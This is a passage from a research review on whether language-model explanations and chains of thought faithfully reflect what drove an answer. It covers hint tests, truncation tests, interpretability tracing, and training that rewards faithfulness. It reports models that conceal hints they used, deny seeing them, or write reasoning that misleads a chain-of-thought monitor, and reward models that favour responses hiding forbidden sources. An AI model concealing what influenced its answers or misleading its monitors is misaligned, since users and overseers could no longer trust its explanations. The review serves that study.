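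The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Carton and colleagues selected highlights for training by whether they were sufficient for the model to answer correctly, but their gains came from several changes at once. Kamp and colleagues trained on all the highlights and looked for a relation with sufficiency afterwards, so they didn't test whether selecting sufficient ones would help. On HateXplain, they mostly got better results from every word that any annotator had marked than from only the words that all annotators had marked. This fits Carton and colleagues' finding that leaving out useful words does more harm than including useless ones.

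### Larger models

Most of these results come from models that are small and old by current standards. Kamp and colleagues' models had 110 to 160 million parameters, and most of the other language models in these studies were about that size or smaller. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The accuracy gains and losses may not apply to current models, since a model that already does a task well may have less to learn from marked words.

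Kamp and colleagues also describe work on somewhat larger models. Xie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to produce explanations by steering its attention towards criteria such as sufficiency. Krishna and colleagues (2023) and Bhan and colleagues (2024) improved the answers of models such as Mistral 7B by adding explanations from attribution methods to the prompt. People didn't choose the highlighted words in these two prompting studies, so the studies don't show what human highlights would add.

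Only the developer of a closed commercial model can apply penalties to its attention or gradients. A lower penalty is still ambiguous in a larger model. If only the last layer's attention has to match the human highlights, a model with more layers has more places where it can use words that people didn't highlight.

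## Testing written explanations and reasoning

Researchers can test a highlight by deleting the highlighted words, but a written explanation may contain few words from the input to delete. To test a written explanation, they can instead add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the new explanation mentions it. They can also damage a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

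### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test. Researchers insert words into the input until the model's answer changes, then look for those words in the new explanation. If none appear, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. Changing the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit" changes the answer to "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. But the new explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

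Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5, a small language model, that they had trained on human-written explanations. A second model proposed text to insert into the input. When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation left out the inserted text 41–53% of the time on the inference task and 75–86% of the time on commonsense questions. The researchers warn against reading these results as overall rates of unfaithfulness, partly because a longer search could find more failures.

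An inserted word can also affect the answer indirectly. For example, "blue" may have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that its answer was in fact based on height. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, and argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway.

Researchers have also tested explanations by turning them into new inputs. In one case, a model answered "neutral" about a crowd outside a building and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", which contradicted its explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* argues that many such tests measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation shows how it reached its answer.

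*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that an explanation can always pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input, which includes the inserted word. This would be a serious problem if developers used the test as a reward in training. The test also measures effects crudely. It counts a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but ignores one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

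Siegel and colleagues instead measure how far each insertion moves the model's probabilities:

distance = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|

If "neutral" falls from 80% to 10%, "contradiction" rises from 10% to 80%, and "entailment" stays at 10%, the distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0) = 0.7. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in a text paired with the sentence "The horses are scrawny" produced a distance of that size. The model's new explanation mentioned the inserted word: the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny.

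Over many insertions, they then calculate the correlation between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. Repeating the whole input no longer helps, because the explanation has to include influential words and leave out the others. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, writing its explanation after the answer, the two tests gave these results:

| Task | Inserted word missing when the answer changed (low is good) | Correlation (high is good) |
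|---|---|---|
| Inference | 29% | 0.41 |
| Commonsense questions | 24% | 0.08 |
| Finding the sentence that defies common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

The explanations of commonsense questions scored best on the older test and worst on the newer one. They tended to be wordy and repeat much of the input, so a word's presence in the explanation was weak evidence that it had influenced the answer. Writing the explanation before the answer lowered the correlation on the first two tasks and raised it on the third.

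Both tests only look for the word. "A man in a blue suit is never tall" would pass, although it misdescribes what "blue" did.

### Biasing the prompt

A model can also respond to features of a prompt that are irrelevant to the question. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the chains of thought never mentioned the ordering.

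Suppose a prompt contains several solved questions, all with the answer B, and then asks whether "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is (A) positive or (B) negative. The model answers B and writes that "seductive" suggests a film that manipulates its audience. A reader would see a debatable interpretation of one word. But if the model answers A when the solved questions have mixed answers, the run of B answers probably caused its first answer.

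In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hints to test 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

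Young tests whether a model used a hint by asking each question twice, with and without the hint. Young counts the hint as used if the answer changes to the hinted option. For example, a model may answer A on its own but C after reading that a professor favours C. The mention rate is the share of these changed answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. According to Young's account of the study, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omission. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

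Young's mention rates were higher, but varied a lot between hints:

| Kind of hint | Young's version | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 54% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 70% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this option | 78% |
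| Unethical information | Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted option always comes first | not included |

Across the five kinds of hint with reported rates, the average acknowledgement rate was 70%, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek R1 reached 75%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. His hint about the stolen answer key, for example, included an instruction to use the information.

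The measured rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. The rates above come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's other method counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. It gave an average of 83%, and 97% instead of 54% for the professor hint. A chain that includes "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" could pass the phrase check without acknowledging any influence.

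All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, and models may acknowledge helpful hints at a different rate. He cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young also searched for keywords in the chain of thought and the final reply separately. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. His conclusion that models suppress the acknowledgement is too strong, because the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that contains little more than a letter also leaves out the rest of the reasoning. Still, a user who sees only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

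### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Hint tests check whether a chain of thought leaves something out. Researchers can also check whether the model uses what the chain contains. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant.

One question concerns an invented people, the Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and chooses the correct option, 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then interfere in two ways:

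- **Truncation:** they cut the chain after each sentence and ask for an answer. If the model already chooses 7.2% before the multiplication, it didn't need that step.
- **Added mistakes:** they change a step and let the model continue from there. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculates 6%, which isn't among the options, and chooses 4.67%. Its answer followed the damaged reasoning.

Each test gives a score that is zero if interfering with the chain of reasoning never changes the answer, and rises the more the answer depends on the chain.

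| Task | Truncation score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logical reasoning | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on each of three school science tasks. Its effect on accuracy poorly predicted how often it changed the answer. On logical reasoning, for example, it often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

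Larger, more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could answer without it. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that a model can depend on reasoning that is unfaithful. Each of their tests is meant to rule out one way for the reasoning to be unfaithful.

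Two more of their tests looked at what else about the chain might help the model. Replacing the chain with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over having no chain, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the exact phrasing doesn't carry hidden information.

As in the counterfactual test, checking only whether the answer changes misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of truncation by how much the logarithm of the answer's probability falls. If the answer "7.2%" has a probability of 0.9 with the full chain and 0.3 without its last two sentences, the fall is log(0.9) − log(0.3), about 1.1, even if "7.2%" is still the most likely answer.

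Readers can sometimes see that an answer didn't follow from the written steps. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle problem in which a model calculates one side as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the steps literally would get the wrong answer, so the model must have done some of the work without writing it down.

### Is an unmentioned hint unfaithful?

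A chain of thought can fail the hint test but pass a truncation or corruption test. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that many chains that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any readable account of a model's computation must leave something out.

Zaman and Srivastava gave five models hints that came from a professor, appeared in metadata or used black squares to mark an option. In the three smaller models, roughly 80% or more of the chains of thought that led to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then put these chains through two other tests. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the original chain as faithful if the answer changes. The other retrains the model to "unlearn" one step at a time, then asks it the question again without a chain. If unlearning any step changes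 the answer, the whole chain counts as faithful.

These are the results for the professor hint on OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Changed answers with the hint unmentioned | Of those, faithful by the dots test | Of those, faithful by the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 233 of 292 (80%) | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 54 of 54 (100%) | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
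| Llama 3, 8B | 175 of 179 (98%) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 120 of 174 (69%) | 15 of 120 (13%) | not tested |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 55 of 84 (65%) | 31 of 55 (56%) | not tested |

The tests often disagree, but how much they disagree depends on the model and the hint. On the same questions, only 1 of Llama 3.3's 471 failed chains passed the dots test when the hint was in metadata.

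The high unlearning figures should be read with caution. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, which left 15 of Llama 3's 175 cases. A chain passes if even one step is influential, so longer chains have more chances to pass. Unlearning also changed between 0.5% and 7.5% of answers to other questions, so some passes may be accidental.

Zaman and Srivastava's more direct evidence comes from mediation analysis, which splits a hint's effect into two parts. Here p is the probability of the hinted answer:

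- direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)
- indirect effect = p(original question, chain written after the hint) − p(original question, original chain)

Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain of thought raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but using the chain the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points through the chain alone.

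For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero in all nine combinations of small model and dataset, although none of the chains mentioned the hint. The chains therefore influenced the answers. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares.

But a hint can influence a chain without the chain revealing it. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples, a model that had seen a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. In other cases, the hinted chains contained new factual errors. A reader of such a chain learns which argument the model used, but not that it would have argued for something else without the hint. Similarly, a bank's model might check applications from certain postcodes more closely for faults, then refuse an applicant because of the debts it finds.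 "Her debts are too high" would be true, but it would not tell her that the model would have accepted her if she had a different postcode.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what faithfulness requires. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation, so an explanation that leaves out a decisive hint fails their standard. Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test measures only whether an explanation reports the hint, and that requiring it to mention one particular factor confuses faithfulness with plausibility. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

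A chain of thought that makes a false claim about the hint is also hard to defend as merely incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hints in a question while demonstrably using them.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, the chance rose to almost 90% with 16 chains. For the metadata and black-square hints, it stayed nearly flat in most models. They take the rise as a sign that the single chains were incomplete, arguing that random variation would produce similar growth for every kind of hint.

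This argument is weak because differences in how often a single chain mentions the hint can produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. If each chain independently had a 20% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it 97% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, the figure would be under 2%. A user also normally sees only one chain, so a possible mention in another doesn't help her.

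The language model used to classify whether a chain acknowledged the hint was also unreliable. Its labels matched human labels 80% of the time, but it detected only 31% of the real acknowledgements. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

### Looking inside the model

Tests on inputs and chains of thought show that something influenced an answer, but not how it did so. Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes trace how the model produced the answer and compare that with its explanation.

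In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how it said it did. Their study, which Barez and colleagues summarise, used attribution graphs to map how internal features influence one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can link to a meaning. The model combined features that calculate with others that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1, then add the tens to get 95.

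That description gives a correct way to add the numbers, so a reader has no reason to doubt it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake when they gave sensible reasons that had little to do with their choices. But the model was asked for this description after it had answered, so the result doesn't show that a chain of thought written before the answer would be equally wrong.

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. The internal trace showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would produce the hinted answer.

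Zaman and Srivastava also looked for unmentioned hints inside their models. They translated intermediate values into the words those values made most likely. In chains that never mentioned a professor, words from the hint still appeared in these translations, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. This shows that information about the hint was present while the model wrote, but not that it affected the answer at those points.

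Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried to find where a hint takes effect in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. On a question about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimages. When told that a Stanford professor favoured the reconstruction of trade routes, it chose that instead. The professor hint changed 48 answers in this way, from the right one to the hinted wrong one.

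Li and colleagues copied internal values from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference returned:

restoration = (patched margin − hinted margin) / (clean margin − hinted margin)

The margin is the correct answer's score minus the hinted answer's score. If the margin is 3 without the hint, −1 with it, and 1 after the copying, then the copying recovers 2 of the 4 points lost, so restoration is 50%. If a place in the model specifically carries the hint's influence, copying there should produce more restoration on questions where the hint changed the answer than on control questions where it didn't.

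None of seven analyses reliably found such a place. Four compared changed cases with controls, varying how the controls were matched, which answer position was hinted, where in the text the copying took place and how the layers were chosen. A fifth searched six layers and the last 24 tokens and found some promising places. The last two tested those places, first together and then on held-out cases, and found less restoration in the changed cases than in the controls. The influence may be spread across the model, or these methods may be unable to find it. Li and colleagues say their result doesn't show that the chains are unfaithful.

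They had somewhat more success with a different task, in which models looked for security flaws in code. They found a direction in the model's internal values that was associated with writing that a flaw existed. Removing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is only modest evidence that the internal representation of a written step affects the answer, because only 36 of the 59 pairs of verdicts were readable enough to compare.

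In the professor experiment, 73% of a selected set of chains mentioned the professor. That figure isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' mention rates, because the hint hadn't changed the answer for most questions in the set. Mentioning the professor had almost no correlation with restoration (0.006), but 30 chains are too few to show much. Li and colleagues couldn't check whether the chains that mentioned the professor described his influence correctly, because they had found no place where they could switch that influence off.

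## Training models on human judgements of written explanations

Written explanations often leave out something that changed the answer, so developers have good reason to train models to write better ones. Human judgements are the obvious training data, but most of them aren't about faithfulness.

### What the feedback labels

One approach is to collect explanations for a model to imitate. For e-SNLI, a dataset for the inference task, Camburu and colleagues (2018) had people explain why each label was right. A model can learn from these explanations how people justify a label, but they don't show why the model itself would choose it. The T5 models that so often failed the counterfactual test were also trained on human-written explanations.

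People can also judge a model's own reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark single steps in a model's solutions to maths problems, then trained a reward model on the marks. The marks record whether a step is correct, not whether the model used it. If a model finds "7.2%" in an answer key and then writes "30% of 24% is 7.2%", the step gets a good mark because the arithmetic is right, even though the model didn't use it to get the answer. Every step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 would also get a good mark, although the model used a different method. Conversely, if a model multiplies wrongly, relies on the result and reports the step accurately, the step gets a bad mark.

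Step marks can still improve answers if the model relies on its steps. They just don't tell the developer whether it does.

### Rewarding responses that hide a forbidden source

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied what happens when a model can get a better answer by breaking an instruction and the reward model receives only the text.

In the first task, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt contained a "math book" with solutions to two problems, including the one the model had to solve, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the second task, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker's service. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

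To test whether the model obeyed, the researchers replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Before any further training, the model solved 74.8% of the algebra problems with the solution available and 56.7% without it. It reported using the solutions in only 1.6% of its responses. On the pronoun task, it gave the stereotyped answer 60.3% of the time with the profession and 55.6% without it.

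The researchers then used two existing reward models to score responses. On the algebra task, correct answers scored higher than wrong ones, but correct answers that admitted using the solutions scored lower than correct answers that didn't. The reward models couldn't detect secret use of the solutions, which is another instance of the same-score problem. Without the instruction, correct responses scored high even when they admitted using the solutions.

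A reward model can influence responses without any training. The model writes 16 responses, and the reward model picks the best one. With the larger reward model, this had the following effect:

| | Algebra: correct | Algebra: admits using solutions | Pronouns: stereotyped | Pronouns: admits using stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 75.2% | 2.7% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Best of 16 | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |

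The rise in algebra accuracy overstates how much more the chosen responses relied on the solution. The accuracy gap between having the solution and not having it narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0, so choosing the best of 16 helped more when the solution was missing. Much of the improvement must come from the reward model scoring good maths highly. The pronoun result is stronger evidence, because the corresponding gap grew from 7.6 points to 20.9 while admissions rose by only 7 points.

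Ferreira and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation to train the model on the reward models' preferences. For each prompt, they took ten responses, paired the highest-scoring valid one with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model to favour the first. In seven of eight comparisons, the trained model's results depended more on the forbidden information than before, while admissions rose more slowly or fell.

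The next table counts individual unfaithful responses. A response counts if it gives the correct or stereotyped answer without disclosing use of the forbidden source, and the model no longer gives that answer when the source is removed. The "majority" columns use the most common result among 16 responses. The rows with warnings show the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Training | Algebra, single response | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single response | Pronouns, majority |
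|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| – with broad warnings | 24.5% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| – with narrow warnings | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| – with broad warnings | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| – with narrow warnings | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

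Ordinary preference training increased unfaithful responses in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions were on the pronoun task with the smaller reward model, so the effect depends partly on the reward model.

### Telling the reward model what influenced the answer

The remedy gives the reward model evidence that isn't in the response. The researchers run the prompt again without the forbidden information and compare the two answers. The broad version of the remedy adds a sentence to the first response whenever the answers differ, while the narrow version adds it only if the first answer was correct or stereotyped and the second wasn't. In this sentence, the model "admits" using the solutions or a stereotype. The reward model then scores the response with the sentence attached.

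Warnings reduced unfaithful responses in 14 of the 16 comparisons with ordinary preference training. They worked much better on the pronoun task than on algebra, where the majority results stayed above the 27.2% recorded before training. When the larger reward model picked the best of 16 responses, narrow warnings closed 41% of the gap between having and lacking the solution on algebra and 71% on the pronoun task. Broad warnings closed 9% and 32%. Adding the warning to every response did little, so the benefit doesn't come from the wording alone.

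Suspect responses get the warning whether or not the model admits using the forbidden source, so hiding that use no longer gives the model an advantage. But the warning gives the model more reason to stop using the source than to admit using it. Admissions still usually became more common after training with warnings.

The method also requires the developer to know which information the model might misuse and to write a version of the prompt without it. This is easy for a planted solution but much harder for an influence nobody has thought of. Narrow warnings also require knowing which answer is correct or stereotyped. Broad warnings don't, but they are false when a model changes its answer between two runs by chance, which may happen. In a small follow-up with programming questions, narrow warnings reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons, while admissions hardly changed.

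The pronoun results are also less certain than the algebra results. Another language model judged whether each response contained an admission, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 95% of a sample of algebra responses but only 79% of pronoun responses.

The two reward models rated the responses in these experiments in place of people, so the percentages don't show how often a human judge would reward a concealed shortcut. A maths teacher might be suspicious of a correct answer with thin working, but if the working looked sound, she would have the same basic difficulty as the reward models in detecting a shortcut.

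*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, its wrong answers more often convinced human evaluators who had limited time to check them. This finding concerns incorrect answers rather than unfaithful explanations, but the incentive is similar because training rewards responses that evaluators approve, even when the evaluators have missed a flaw.

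A developer can also hide the reasoning from the grader. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments in which a monitor read the chain of thought throughout training and the model learned to write reasoning that misled the monitor. Hiding the chain of thought prevents a grader from directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look innocent, but it doesn't reward faithfulness.

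### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

Developers could instead reward a model for passing faithfulness tests. This doesn't require people to judge the explanation, because the label comes from the model's own answers to altered inputs.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turned the counterfactual test into a reward. In one example, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he did it to be helpful. Inserting "secretly" before "stayed" changes the answer to "to take credit". The new explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If the insertion hadn't changed the answer, the explanation would get a reward of 1 for leaving the word out.

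The researchers made half of the insertions influential, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion earns the reward only half the time. They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion was influential and whether the model mentioned it. A model that mentioned 80% of the influential insertions and 20% of the others would score 0.6.

They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, each with 8 billion parameters, on e-SNLI and questions about social situations. Some models' training examples contained random inserted words, and others' contained phrases such as a teacher's opinion about the answer. Before training, the correlations were near zero. On new examples from the same datasets, they rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words. With opinions, the reported correlations are 0.66 and 0.61, but the paper gives the same pair for a different kind of training,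 so one pair may be a mistake.

The other kind of training only required models to say yes or no to whether an insertion had changed the answer. When the insertions were random words, the models learned this about as well as the rewarded models learned to mention influential words. But they usually still gave generic explanations that left out the influence, so a model can apparently learn to recognise an influence without learning to mention it when explaining its answer.

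The rewarded models also did well on datasets they hadn't trained on, but their gains mostly didn't carry over from one kind of insertion to the other. The exception was Llama, which reached a correlation of 0.18 on inserted opinions after training on inserted random words. This might be a first sign of a general tendency to report influences, but Qwen didn't show this transfer, and training on opinions didn't help with random words.

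Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward and found no significant increase in copying from the prompt. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they may also omit useful context. As with the older test, an explanation can score well by mentioning the right word even if it misdescribes the word's effect.

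Another problem is that the researchers labelled which insertions were influential before training began and didn't update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting towards the old labels. A reward based on the current model's answers would avoid this, but it would require running the model on altered inputs throughout training.

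### Training on constructed explanations

A developer can also work out what a faithful explanation should contain and train the model to produce it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with one-word explanations for sentiment, news topics and the inference task. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. From that word they built explanations in three styles:

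- **Naming:** the model names the word, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early."
- **Blanking:** the model rewrites the text with that word blanked out.
- **Editing:** the model replaces the word to change the answer, for example with "love".

The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 of these explanations for each task and style. They then made the edits to the inputs that the models' new explanations implied and counted how often the answer changed. The share of changed answers rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on the sentiment task, it rose from 14% to 26% for naming, 11% to 20% for blanking and 30% to 60% for editing. Training on correct labels instead of explanations produced no comparable improvement.

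The constructed explanations for naming that the model was trained on passed only 30% of the time in that model, because other words often make up for a missing one. The trained model's own rate of 26% was close to that.

Models trained to name one word also did better when they could name several, and on tasks they hadn't trained on. After training on sentiment, the larger model's score for naming rose by 7 points on the inference task and 4 on news. Gains in blanking and editing didn't carry over reliably to new tasks.

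Training in one style helped with the others. A model that had learned to name influential words also got better at blanking or replacing them. This is partly to be expected, since all three tests measure whether changing the chosen words changes the answer. The improvement doesn't show that the model's explanations would mention a hint it had followed.

Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in classification accuracy, but their own figures show that training on one of the styles cut accuracy on news topics from 75% to 53% in the smaller model and from 82% to 60% in the larger one. Such a large drop makes the faithfulness scores harder to compare, because a model that has become less certain of its answers may change them more easily, and an explanation can then pass the test for that reason alone.

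### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

If different tests measure the same thing, training a model to pass one should help it pass the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, checked this for chains of thought. They sampled several chains for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

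Four of their tests alter the chain by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless symbols. Another compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the chain. The last is the unlearning test, which they score by the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. The researchers used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, on school science and logic.

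| Trained on | Tested on | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four tests that alter the chain | Another of the four | 96 of 144 |
| One of the four tests that alter the chain | Unlearning test | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning test | The five other tests | 47 of 55 |

If training had no effect on the other tests, about half the combinations would improve by chance. The gains therefore carry over, but unevenly. Training on added mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest the two tests reward different behaviour, since the answer should change after a mistake but stay the same after a rewording.

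The gains were also small. Averaged over all the tests, preference training raised scores by 0.020 and imitation by 0.013, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Direct training on the unlearning test raised the share of influential steps by about five percentage points on the science questions.

Combining models had a larger effect. The researchers added together the parameter changes from two Llama models, one trained on shortened chains and one trained on meaningless symbols. On the science questions, cutting the chain short originally reduced the probability of the model's answer by 12 points. The drop grew to 15 points after training on shortened chains and to 38 after combining the models, so the combined model's answers depended more on its chains. But it did slightly worse on rewording, because its answers also varied more with how the chains were worded.

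In one example, a model asked for a good strategy to improve health chose a spa trip, then wrote that the main benefits of a spa might not improve health in general. After training, it chose the same option and justified it by saying that rest is good for health. Most people would presumably find the second explanation more convincing, so training for faithfulness needn't make explanations less plausible.

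Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable training target because its gains carried over most consistently. That advice may be premature, because the test partly measures a side effect of unlearning. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues found substantial faithfulness scores even when models unlearned irrelevant knowledge or the same content with its words shuffled. Scores on several tests could also rise together because the answer depends more on the chain, even if the chain still omits an important influence. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests, which look for such omissions, because the results depend so much on how researchers decide whether a model has admitted using the hint.

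None of these three studies, which trained models on faithfulness tests, asked people what they thought of the new explanations. Cheah and colleagues list the lack of plausibility and preference ratings as a limitation. Doi and colleagues leave open whether their explanations help people predict a model's answers. Sun and colleagues argue that people couldn't meaningfully judge the faithfulness of a chain of thought. That is a good reason not to use human ratings to measure faithfulness, but ratings would still show whether training had made the explanations harder to understand.

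### Rewarding better human decisions

People's decisions are another kind of feedback. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write explanations that help people tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a text.

The explanations were hints about what to look for and did not state a verdict. One hint for an AI-written post pointed to "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" such as "pumped but pretty nervous too". The researchers first showed hints from existing models to 2,452 volunteers and collected 21,263 decisions. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, little better than guessing.

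Asking people to judge every new hint during training would be slow, so the researchers built a simulator that predicts how likely people are to call a text AI-written after reading a particular hint. On texts it hadn't seen, it predicted individual decisions correctly 71% of the time. People disagreed with each other enough that even a perfect predictor with the same information would have managed only about 73% on the collected decisions. Training then rewarded each hint according to q, the simulator's estimate of the probability that a person would decide correctly:

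reward = 1 + log q, but never below −5

A hint that gives people an 80% chance of deciding correctly earns 0.78, and one that gives them a 20% chance earns −0.61.

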